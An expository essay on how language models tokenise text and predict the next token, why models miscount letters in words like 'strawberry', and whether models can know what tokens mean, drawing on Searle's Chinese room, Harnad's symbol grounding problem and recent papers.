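# Next-token prediction and whether a model trained on it can know what its tokens mean

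## How a model learns to predict the next token, and why that raises a question about meaning

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It produces text one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before a model can hold a conversation, its developers train it on trillions of words from books, websites and computer code. At each point in this text, the model must assign a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far.

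The model predicts the next token using only numbers. A separate program converts each token to an integer before the model receives it, and converts the model's output back into text. Some philosophers and linguists conclude that the model cannot know what any token means, because its training included the number for "cabinet" many thousands of times but no actual cabinets. Others reply that predicting human writing well requires learning a great deal about the things people write about. The dispute is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), covers the sceptical case about linguistic understanding in one section and the replies in another.

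### From a sentence to the next token

The tokeniser, whose construction the next section explains, splits the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" into five tokens and looks up an integer for each, called the token ID. The IDs might be 791, 7039, 311, 279 and 22643. These are made up, but real IDs are almost as arbitrary. An ID's size has no significance, and engineers could shuffle every ID before training and get an equivalent model.

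The model uses each token's ID as a row number in a table. That row holds the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) adjusted during training. Five tokens give five vectors, and the model doesn't use IDs again until the output. At this stage, the vector for "keys" is the same in a sentence about cabinets as in one about pianos.

The vectors then pass through the layers of a transformer, the network design behind most language models. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at every position using a weighted mixture of information from other positions, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. In a model that writes text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because otherwise it could draw on the token the model is being trained to predict. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe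 the vectors as starting out generic and becoming more specific to their context layer by layer. In the example sentence, the next word should probably be "are", because "keys" is plural, but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". To predict "are", the model needs the vector at the last position to include the information that the noun three tokens back is plural.

After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, produces 100,278 scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary held only "are", "were" and "is", with scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

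The software then picks one token, either by taking the most probable or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. If the software picks "are", it appends that token to the sequence and runs the calculation again on six tokens, then on seven. According to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), the loop stops when the model generates a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a preset limit. A page of output takes several hundred repetitions.

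### The objective and its cost in bits

Predicting one token at a time may look like a narrow task, but it covers whole texts. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any sequence of tokens t₁ to tₙ is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is an identity, so it requires no assumptions about language. A model that had every next-token probability right would also have the right probability for every text, from a sentence to a novel.

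Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, usually cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.32 bits. If it gave 0.05, the loss is 4.32 bits. The difference is exactly four bits because the first probability is 2⁴, or sixteen, times the second. The loss is zero when the right token gets a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, write out the general formula, a sum over the whole vocabulary in which every term except the one for the correct token is multiplied by zero.

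Multiplying the probabilities of tokens corresponds to adding their losses. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and then 0.05 to the two tokens of a text, the text has a joint probability of 0.04 and a total loss of 4.64 bits, or 2.32 bits per token. Raising 2 to the power of 2.32 gives a perplexity of 5, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

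During training, the real text always supplies the next token, whatever the model would have picked, so one long passage yields thousands of predictions and nobody has to label anything. After each batch, an algorithm calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, then applies the changes. The loss has no term for truth or meaning. If the training text contains the sentence "The moon is made of cheese", raising the probability of "cheese" at that point lowers the loss.

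### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, a mathematician, studied how well people predict text decades before today's language models. His *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, published in January 1951, reported experiments in which people guessed a text letter by letter. He wanted to measure the "enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language" that he wrote every speaker implicitly has. In one trial a reader guessed each letter of an unfamiliar passage, learned the answer and went on to the next. The reader got 89 of 129 letters right, counting spaces. The errors fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways. In a second trial the reader kept guessing until each letter was right, and got 79 of 102 on the first guess.

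Shannon then imagined that the reader had an identical twin, who would make the same guesses. Someone could send the twin a dash for each correct guess and the right letter for each wrong one, and the twin could recover the whole passage by filling in the dashes. The better the reader predicts, the fewer letters need to be sent, so a good predictor can be used to compress text. From trials in which readers had seen roughly the previous hundred letters, Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 for letters and spaces drawn at random.

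Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, call performance at this game "essentially the objective function for training large language models". *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that the tasks differ, since Shannon's readers had to name a letter while a language model has to estimate probabilities. The tasks do differ, which is why Shannon could only bound the entropy from the order of his readers' guesses, whereas researchers can read a model's probabilities directly.

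Scheibner and colleagues tested four models on contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. On ordinary web text, prediction kept improving over the whole range with no sign of levelling off, though on poetry it seemed to reach a plateau. In the one model they trained themselves, short-range prediction was close to its final quality early in training, while long-range prediction improved much more slowly. Spelling and local grammar cannot explain why text several pages back makes a token easier to predict. Some of the gain may come from recurring names and a steady topic, and some from a story or an argument whose later parts depend on its earlier ones.

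### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and largest stage. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Developers then post-train the model, first on example conversations and then on human rankings of its answers or rewards for correct results. The finished chatbot still produces one token at a time, but it has been shaped by more than next-token prediction. Pretraining minimises prediction error, but it does not follow that a model does nothing except predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". It leaves out post-training, and it treats the pressure that formed a system as a full description of the system. Natural selection, for example, favoured whatever left more offspring, and it produced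 eyes that can see. Gomes and Shyam similarly treat next-token prediction as a method of acquiring language, which leaves open what a model can do with that language.

### The number-sequence argument

A more careful sceptic can grant all of this and still deny that the model knows what its tokens mean. A recent version of the case comes from the philosopher Christoph Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models*, published in July 2025. Durt separates context in the broad sense, which includes the situation, the speakers' shared activity and the world they live in, from co-text, which is only the other text around an expression. His case, together with a point from two other philosophers, comes to this:

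1. A language model receives token IDs and returns token IDs, and everything in between is arithmetic.
2. Training therefore supplies only co-text: which tokens occur with which others, and in what order.
3. Numerical relations do not carry their own interpretation. The same sequences could encode English or something else entirely.
4. Knowing what an expression means requires placing it in the broader context in which people use it, and more co-text is no substitute.
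5. So a language model does not know what its tokens mean, and cannot learn it from token sequences.

Durt also applies the conclusion to robots. He argues that sensors and motors would only give a model more data that relates to other data. He writes that "for LLMs, there is nothing outside of co-text."

Transformers work on images, proteins and brain scans as well as text, once something has turned the data into vectors. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) concludes that a transformer has no way of knowing whether its vectors encode words, amino acids, somebody's browser history or "the brain activity of a fish".

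The first two premises accurately describe a text-only model in pretraining, but one supporting claim needs correcting. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the letters of "bat" get the same vector whether the writer means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true of the embedding table, but attention then changes the vector according to the preceding text, so "bat" will have a different vector after a paragraph about cricket than after one about caves. Their point still holds in part, because two people who type exactly the same text will produce the same vectors, whatever each of them meant.

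Most of the dispute concerns the other two premises. Token IDs are arbitrary, as the shuffling example showed, but the pattern in which they occur is not. Whether a rich enough pattern could fit only one world is partly a mathematical question, covered in a later section.

The premise about broader context depends on how people learn words from other words, and Durt tests it with the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. The computer scientist Christopher Manning had argued that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai learns part of the word's meaning when told it is like a traditional Indian oboe. If meaning consists of such connections, Manning reasoned, language models learn meanings too. Durt answers that the explanation works only because the listener already knows what oboes, India and music are. Someone who knew "shehnai" only through its relations to equally unknown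 words would not understand it. He adds that babies make sense of other people's behaviour and of shared situations before they have any words, so human language learning never starts from text alone.

Gomes and Shyam reply that nobody has direct access to the world. Most of what a person knows rests on earlier knowledge, much of it other people's, and over centuries people who dealt with the world have written down an immense amount of what they knew. This weakens any requirement that speakers have encountered what they talk about. It answers Durt's observation about babies less well, because a child has some starting point outside language, and it is not obvious what a model's starting point would be.

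Durt does not think that language models merely parrot their training text. The patterns they extract come from human language use, so operations on co-text can make up for a surprising amount of missing context. A related paper, *Co-textual dopes* (Pütz, 2025), points out that in a typed chat the human participant also relies mainly on co-text. On this view, we should expect models to give fluent and useful answers, so a high test score does not count against the argument. An opponent has to dispute the argument's account of what understanding requires.

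### The argument from prediction to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, argued the opposite in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever replied that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". To compress the statistics of text, he said, a system has to understand what in the world produces them. People write as they do because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he said that "all of those could be deduced from next-token prediction". Earlier that month he had made the same case to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, describing text as "a projection of the world" (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

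A model lowers its loss whenever it exploits a regularity in the text. The easiest reductions come from common words and phrases, and the next from grammar. After that, further reductions depend on what the text is about. Suppose that on the second page of a story Anna moves the keys from the cabinet to a drawer, and the fifth page reads "Anna went to get the keys and opened the". A model that relies only on word frequencies will favour "door" or "cabinet". A model that has tracked where the keys are can put most of its probability on "drawer". The argument is that, over trillions of tokens, training will favour weights that track such facts.

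There is good evidence that this happens for grammar. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which models trained only on sentences with adjacent subjects and verbs still chose the right verb form when many words separated the two. In another study they cite, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and its verbs stopped agreeing with their subjects. Training on prediction alone produced an internal state that tracks the subject, and the model's output depends on that state.

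Moving from grammar to the world is harder, because grammatical number is a feature of the text and the location of a key is not. Sutskever's sentence also describes what it would take to predict very well, and an actual model might reach a respectable loss through many local shortcuts. The loss alone is not enough to tell whether it has done so. Gomes and Shyam note that the scaling laws, the empirical formulas that relate loss to a model's size and its amount of training data, do not predict performance on tests of abilities such as reasoning. Sutskever later told Patel (2025), in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His two views are compatible, since a system may capture what produced its training text and still apply it poorly to new cases. But the later remark is a reason to look inside particular models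 instead of inferring from the training objective what they have learned.

Durt and Sutskever could also both be right. Durt could accept that training builds an accurate internal map of where Anna's keys are and still deny that anything in the map is about keys. Experiments can show whether the map exists and whether the model uses it, but whether a model with such a map knows what "keys" means depends on what we think knowing a meaning involves.

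### Four things that knowing a meaning could be

One answer is that knowing what a phrase means consists of being connected in the right way to what it refers to. In "The keys are in the cabinet", "the keys" refers to particular metal objects. Philosophers disagree about what kind of connection is needed. Some say it requires perception or action. Others say a speaker can inherit a word's reference from the community that uses it, even if the speaker knows little about the thing or has false beliefs about it.

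Another answer is inferential role, the part that an expression plays in reasoning. Someone who understands the sentence about the keys can conclude that the cabinet is not empty, and that a person who needs the keys should open it. Text-trained models have their best prospects on this account, because text contains many examples of people drawing conclusions. The account also covers expressions such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which have a clear use in thought but no obvious object to point at. However, Millière and Buckner recall that the philosopher Ned Block's influential version tied inferences to the senses and to behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward form. They also doubt whether statistical correlations between tokens amount to inferences at all.

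Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Sita, who sees a bat used in sports stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". They expect most people to judge what she said false, even though the words would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment, so her intention must help determine what she said. To understand her, a listener has to recover that intention. A model might be good at recovering people's intentions without having any of its own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument is that without intentions of its own, a model produces meaningless output, however apt it looks to the reader.

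Finally, people sometimes mean conscious understanding, the experience of a sentence making sense. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. They also cite a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. The nine cases that follow mainly test reference, inferential role and the recovery of communicative intent. None of them measures consciousness, so a model's results on them can't settle whether it experiences anything.

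## How text becomes numbers, and the letters in “strawberry”

An informal version of the number-sequence argument is that the model "never sees words", and people often cite as evidence that chatbots used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". The strength of that evidence depends on how a tokeniser divides text and what information is lost when it does.

### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

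No list of whole words is complete, because people keep writing new names, compounds and misspellings. Single letters can spell any word, but they make a text several times longer, so it takes more computation to process. Most language models use a compromise called byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, whose vocabularies were then typically limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words. German was especially difficult for these systems because a phrase like "sewage water treatment plant" can be one long word.

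The algorithm begins with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy corpus in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Every word ends with a marker, shown here as a dot, so the program can restore word boundaries later.

The program first counts all adjacent pairs. The pair "l o" occurs 7 times, five in "low" and two in "lower". The pair "w e" occurs 8 times, and "e s" occurs 9 times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs, "s t" and "t ·", also occur 9 times, so the program takes the pair it came to first. It replaces every "e s" with the single symbol "es", then counts again.

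| Merge | Commonest pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w · / l o w e r · / n e w es t · / w i d es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w · / l o w e r · / n e w est · / w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | l o w · / l o w e r · / n e w est· / w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo w · / lo w e r · / n e w est· / w i d est· |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low · / low e r · / n e w est· / w i d est· |

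After five merges the vocabulary has sixteen entries: ten letters, the end marker and five merged symbols. Developers choose how many merges to run. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a modern vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

To split a new word, the tokeniser applies the merges in the same order. The word "lowest" does not occur in the corpus. It starts as seven symbols. The first three merges build "est·" and the last two build "low", leaving two tokens. "Newer" contains none of the merged pairs, so it stays in six pieces. A linguist would also divide "lowest" into "low" and "est", but the algorithm found this split by counting, without any knowledge of grammar.

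Each entry then gets its token ID. The numbering usually follows the order of the merges, so common strings tend to have lower IDs, but any other numbering would work equally well. The proof is in a later section.

### Bytes, and why some languages cost more

If a tokeniser starts from the characters in its corpus, it has no token for a character that the corpus lacks. Many current tokenisers start from bytes instead. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, writes any character, including emoji, as one to four bytes. A tokeniser that starts with all 256 byte values can therefore handle any text.

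The same message can take far more tokens in one language than in another. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two, and a Hindi or Chinese character usually three, so text in some languages starts with more pieces to merge. Developers build the tokeniser from a body of text, and it merges the sequences that are frequent there. If most of that text is English, common English words become single tokens while words in other languages stay in fragments. Barolo notes that this makes models less efficient and less reliable for research in those languages.

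More balanced data may not be enough to fix this. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that token counts vary widely across languages for every type of tokeniser it covers, though they vary least with BPE. Adjusting the amount of tokeniser training text to account for some languages needing more bytes had no detectable effect. Word endings add to the problem. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) found in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's tokeniser uses 19 different tokens for the forms of the German adjective "hoch" (high).

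### Ten letters in three tokens

The GPT-4 tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) gives their IDs as 496, 675 and 15717. "Str" has one r and "berry" has two, but the IDs don't indicate which letters the tokens contain. To answer directly how many r's the word has, a model must have learned that 496 goes with one r, 675 with none and 15717 with two, and it must then add these counts.

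The model also has to learn the spelling of "strawberry" many times over, because capitals and punctuation change how the word is split into tokens. Rabe and colleagues list variants that use 22 distinct tokens between them. For example, the word in capitals after an opening quotation mark becomes "'S", "TR", "AW", "B" and "ERRY".

A model can therefore miscount because it doesn't know how its tokens are spelled, or because it knows and still counts badly. It may also start with a wrong answer before it counts. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) quotes a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. The model spelled "strawberry" out correctly and found three r's, but then wrote, "I remember strawberry having two Rs". It recounted several times before settling on three.

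### How much spelling a model learns anyway

Researchers often test what a model has learned with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some feature from the model's internal numbers. In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained probes to decide, from a token's embedding alone, whether the token contains a particular letter. They reported an average score of 93.7 out of 100 with embeddings from GPT-J, an open model. With random vectors in place of the embeddings, the probes did about as well as guessing.

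That figure is probably too high. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) argues that it applies only to the letter z. Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown supports this, with four of the vowels between 83 and 86. Sato and Sasano also noticed that a probe can gain by guessing that long tokens contain more letters. When they controlled for token length, they measured 84.0% accuracy for GPT-J and 75.5% for the older GPT-2, where guessing would give 50%.

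In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) set a harder test by having the probe write out a token's full spelling. It got 32.9% of unseen tokens exactly right from the embeddings of a mid-sized GPT-2, and none from random vectors. Some of this success came from training on relatives of the test words, because a probe trained on "dog" can more easily spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed such relatives from the probe's training data, the score fell to 16.5%. The embeddings evidently contain a good deal of information about spelling, but not all of it.

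The IDs contain no letters, so a model trained on ordinary text must get information about spelling from the order in which tokens occur. Grammar is one source. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so learning which tokens are adverbs gives a model strong evidence about which ones contain a y. Kaushal and Mahowald found that a probe given only grammatical information scored about 61 at best, well below its score with full embeddings.

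They proposed that inconsistent splitting also helps. After a space, "dictionary" is a single token in GPT's vocabulary. Without the space it is "d" and "ictionary", and the misspelling "dicionary" is "d", "icion" and "ary". They estimated that a word of this length has more than 200 different splits across a large collection of text. A model predicts better if it treats these as the same word, and knowing the letters is the most general way to connect them. In a small experiment with simple word vectors, splitting 5% of words at random raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0. Splitting half lowered it to 62.3, perhaps because each token then occurred too rarely.

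Sato and Sasano trained small GPT-style models on altered text to separate the causes. On normal web text the probe reached 66.7%. Accuracy fell to 53.8% when they replaced each token's string with a fixed random one, which preserved the grammar and sense of sentences but removed any link between a word's spelling and its meaning. In another run they used a tokeniser that cuts words into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" becomes "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 50.1% on blocks that begin a word, no better than guessing, and 80.3% on later blocks. English spelling limits which letters can follow which, so the preceding block provides some information about the letters in the next one.

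The block experiment used small models and English text. Real training data also includes word lists and spelled-out words, from which a larger model could learn more directly. Even so, the experiment is a clear case of a model recovering a property of its tokens that the IDs do not contain.

Researchers have also tried giving models the spelling of tokens. Itzhak and Levy built it into a model's embeddings before training, but after 1,000 training steps the model predicted text no better than an ordinary one. Rabe and colleagues combined each token's embedding with vectors for its first 16 bytes throughout training. Their largest model improved from 12.6% to 27.4% on counting letters, and across model sizes the change was equivalent to saving about 8% of the computation. The permanent connection may explain the difference, since training could overwrite the spelling information in Itzhak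 and Levy's model. Neither version of Rabe and colleagues' model could write a word backwards.

### Whether the tokeniser is to blame for miscounting

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on several kinds of question about the letters in words. GPT-4o got 89.45% of the letter counts right, and the average was 77.34%. The number of tokens in a word was almost unrelated to whether the count was correct (average correlation −0.05). The number of times the letter occurred (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21) were better predictors. Tokenisation was more strongly related to errors about position. Models were worse at identifying where a letter first appears when that letter was inside a long token.

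*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on a different task, counting all the letters in a word. Without written reasoning, the accuracy of the open models tested fell from 97.7% on English words of one token to 46.2% on words of six or more. Longer words take more tokens, so length rather than tokenisation could explain this drop. But the study also used random strings of letters with the same lengths as the English words, which the tokenisers cut into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 letters per token compared with 3.2 for English. Across the whole benchmark, random text was easier than English in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Familiarity should have made English easier, so the smaller pieces are the most likely explanation.

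Both results can hold if tokenisation partly hides letters and counting is a separate weakness. Uzan and Pinter list *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), which tested models on 500 English words, among the works that treat tokenisation as insignificant. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to most letter-counting questions, whatever the word, and scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

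Stronger models do much better, especially when they write out the letters first. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each, with reasoning off and then on. Three of the questions used invented words, such as "waspbewwy", that no model could have memorised. Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. GPT-5.4's accuracy in counting the w's in "waspbewwy" rose from 0% to 100%.

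Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no mistakes in either setting. With reasoning off, they usually spelled the word out in their answers, while the two OpenAI models almost never did. Spelling a word out gives each letter its own token, so the model can count tokens instead of recalling facts about "berry". The model must still know how its tokens are spelled in order to write out the letters, and the near-perfect scores indicate that these models do.

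By autumn 2026, leading models that reason before answering had nearly solved the task of counting letters in a single word. Smaller open models still struggle with longer tasks of this kind. Larni and colleagues asked models to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, and the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time.

### Tokens with an ID and almost no use

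By the end of the toy example, later merges have absorbed every instance of "es", "est" and "lo" in the corpus, but these symbols remain in the vocabulary. Sennrich and colleagues mention a real example, "safeguar", which in their data had always merged into "safeguard". Unused tokens can also arise because developers build the tokeniser before they train the model, and sometimes use different text for each. A string that was common in the tokeniser's data may then be almost absent from the model's.

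If a token never occurs in the training text, no prediction depends on its input embedding, so training cannot improve it. The vector stays close to its random starting values or shrinks towards zero. When a user types the string, the model receives a vector with no learned relation to anything else. Researchers call such tokens glitch tokens. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which Jessica Rumbelow and colleagues publicised. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), glitch tokens often have unusually small or oddly placed embeddings, and they can make a model repeat itself or write something unrelated to the prompt.

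Glitch tokens have causes other than rarity. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 2 models of different sizes shared only 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of about a third, although they had the same tokeniser and training data. The problem has persisted beyond the early examples. In October 2026, *GlitchPatch* proposed repairing glitch tokens in finished models by splitting the affected text differently.

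Glitch tokens show that a token can have an ID without a model having learned how it is used. "SolidGoldMagikarp" had an ID just as "berry" does, and lacked only a history of appearing in text alongside other tokens. Everything a language model has learned about "berry", including its spelling, depends on that kind of history. Durt could accept this and still object that no amount of co-text is enough for meaning.

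### Models that read bytes

If the tokeniser were preventing a model from understanding words, removing it should help. Some models read raw bytes instead of tokens, which makes their sequences much longer. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) explains that these models usually compress the bytes internally to offset this. Some designs group bytes into patches of fixed length. In the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net, two well-known recent designs, the patches vary in length and end at points determined by learned predictions.

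Comparing such models with tokenised ones is difficult. Losses per token can't be compared when the tokens differ, so researchers usually divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that this measure still depends on the tokeniser. Suppose two untrained models give every token the same probability. One has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, so its loss is 8 bits per byte. The other has 65,536 tokens, so its loss is 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte if its tokens average four bytes. The second model's loss per byte is half the first's, even though neither has learned anything.

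Schaeffer and Koyejo examined models that other researchers had trained on the same documents, using the same network design but 85 different tokenisers. Differences in bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores on a mathematics test, and even less on three other benchmarks. Task scores are therefore a better guide than bits per byte to which kind of model is more capable.

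Results on tasks are mixed. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compares byte and BPE models, each with 350 million parameters, trained on matched data. The byte model did better at manipulating characters, the BPE model did better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests, and they tied on the rest. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a more general advantage for bytes. With two additions to the usual training method, their byte models consistently outperformed tokenised ones as size increased. Differences in training method and model design may explain the disagreement, and neither result settles which approach is better for the largest models.

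Wang and colleagues also found that their models, which had no tokeniser and were trained only on prediction, had learned to collect information about neighbouring bytes at certain positions in the text, much as a tokeniser groups letters into units. When the researchers restricted up to a quarter of the middle layers to these positions, the models performed as well as before.

### Spelling is form

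A language model never receives words as a reader does, because the tokeniser removes their spelling. Spelling belongs to form, the observable side of language, as distinct from meaning. Many people who cannot read know what a strawberry is, and someone who can spell "shehnai" may not know that it is a musical instrument. Whether a model counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly is therefore poor evidence of whether it knows what the word means.

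The spelling experiments count against a hasty inference in the number-sequence argument, that a model cannot learn something because the IDs do not contain it. Models recovered much of their tokens' spelling from the order of the IDs. However, the conditions were unusually favourable, because the tokeniser had used the letters to decide where each token began and ended, leaving direct traces of them in the sequence. Strawberries affect the sequence only through what people write about them, and the experiments do not show whether that is enough for a model to learn about strawberries.

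A model that reads bytes receives "strawberry" as 115, 116, 114, 97, 119, 98, 101, 114, 114, 121. The letter r is always 114, so counting r's means counting 114s. But these numbers have no more connection with a red fruit than 496, 675 and 15717 do, so anyone who doubts that a model can know what 15717 refers to has the same reason to doubt it about 98, 101, 114, 114, 121.

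## Three thought experiments: the Chinese room, the dictionary and the octopus

The number-sequence argument is older than language models. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could answer questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding any Chinese. Ten years later the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a symbol could get its meaning from nothing but other symbols. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied both ideas to what a language model can learn from its training text, in a paper that imagines the model as an octopus. Quanta Magazine's oral history of the field (2025) reports that researchers' arguments about meaning and understanding reached a critical point with that paper.

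### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants. Searle objected to what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. He didn't object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

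John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the batches contain background information about restaurants, a story and questions about the story, or that the symbols he passes back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To the people outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

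As an argument, it runs as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, anything that runs the right program for Chinese understands Chinese.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could run any such program by following its rules.
3. That person would still understand no Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding, and strong AI is false.

The argument does not depend on how the program works, so if it is sound, it also applies to a transformer, whose multiplications a person with enough time and paper could do by hand. Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines that produce understanding through their biology. He left open whether other materials could do the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target was functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal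 role, regardless of what it is made of.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

Searle presented his example to several AI researchers, who disagreed about what was wrong with it. Some at Berkeley gave the systems reply, arguing that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

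A defender can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle thought the two were nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He added that anyone who credits the Chinese subsystem with understanding merely because it has inputs, outputs and a program in between must also say that the stomach understands, since digestion fits the same description.

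Searle's answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand, no process he carries out can understand either, which isn't obvious. Someone who memorised a chess program and worked through its calculations could beat a grandmaster without being able to explain a single move, and it would be natural to say that the procedure plays chess well but the person doesn't. This blocks Searle's conclusion but gives no reason to think that the system does understand. Good answers can't be the reason, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. The Chinese room is most convincing about conscious understanding, since the man can tell that the Chinese doesn't make sense to him. It is less convincing about inferential role, because the rules he follows must somehow connect a hamburger being burned with its not being eaten.

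In the robot reply, researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle answered that they had already conceded his main point by adding causal contact with the world to the handling of symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's arms, but he knows none of this and goes on matching shapes. Durt's claim that sensors only give a language model more data is much the same point. However, if reference depends on a causal connection with things, the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the robot's symbols refer to hamburgers. Searle's answer to the robot reply therefore works only if he has already defeated the systems reply.

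He also considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is his closest case to a neural network. He replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man open and close valves according to a rulebook until the right answer came out. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. He thought a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not whatever in real neurons produces understanding.

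### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) accepted Searle's conclusion and asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself. A computer of the kind Searle described handles symbols purely by their shape. People can interpret the symbols, as they can the words in a book, but in both cases the meaning comes from the people.

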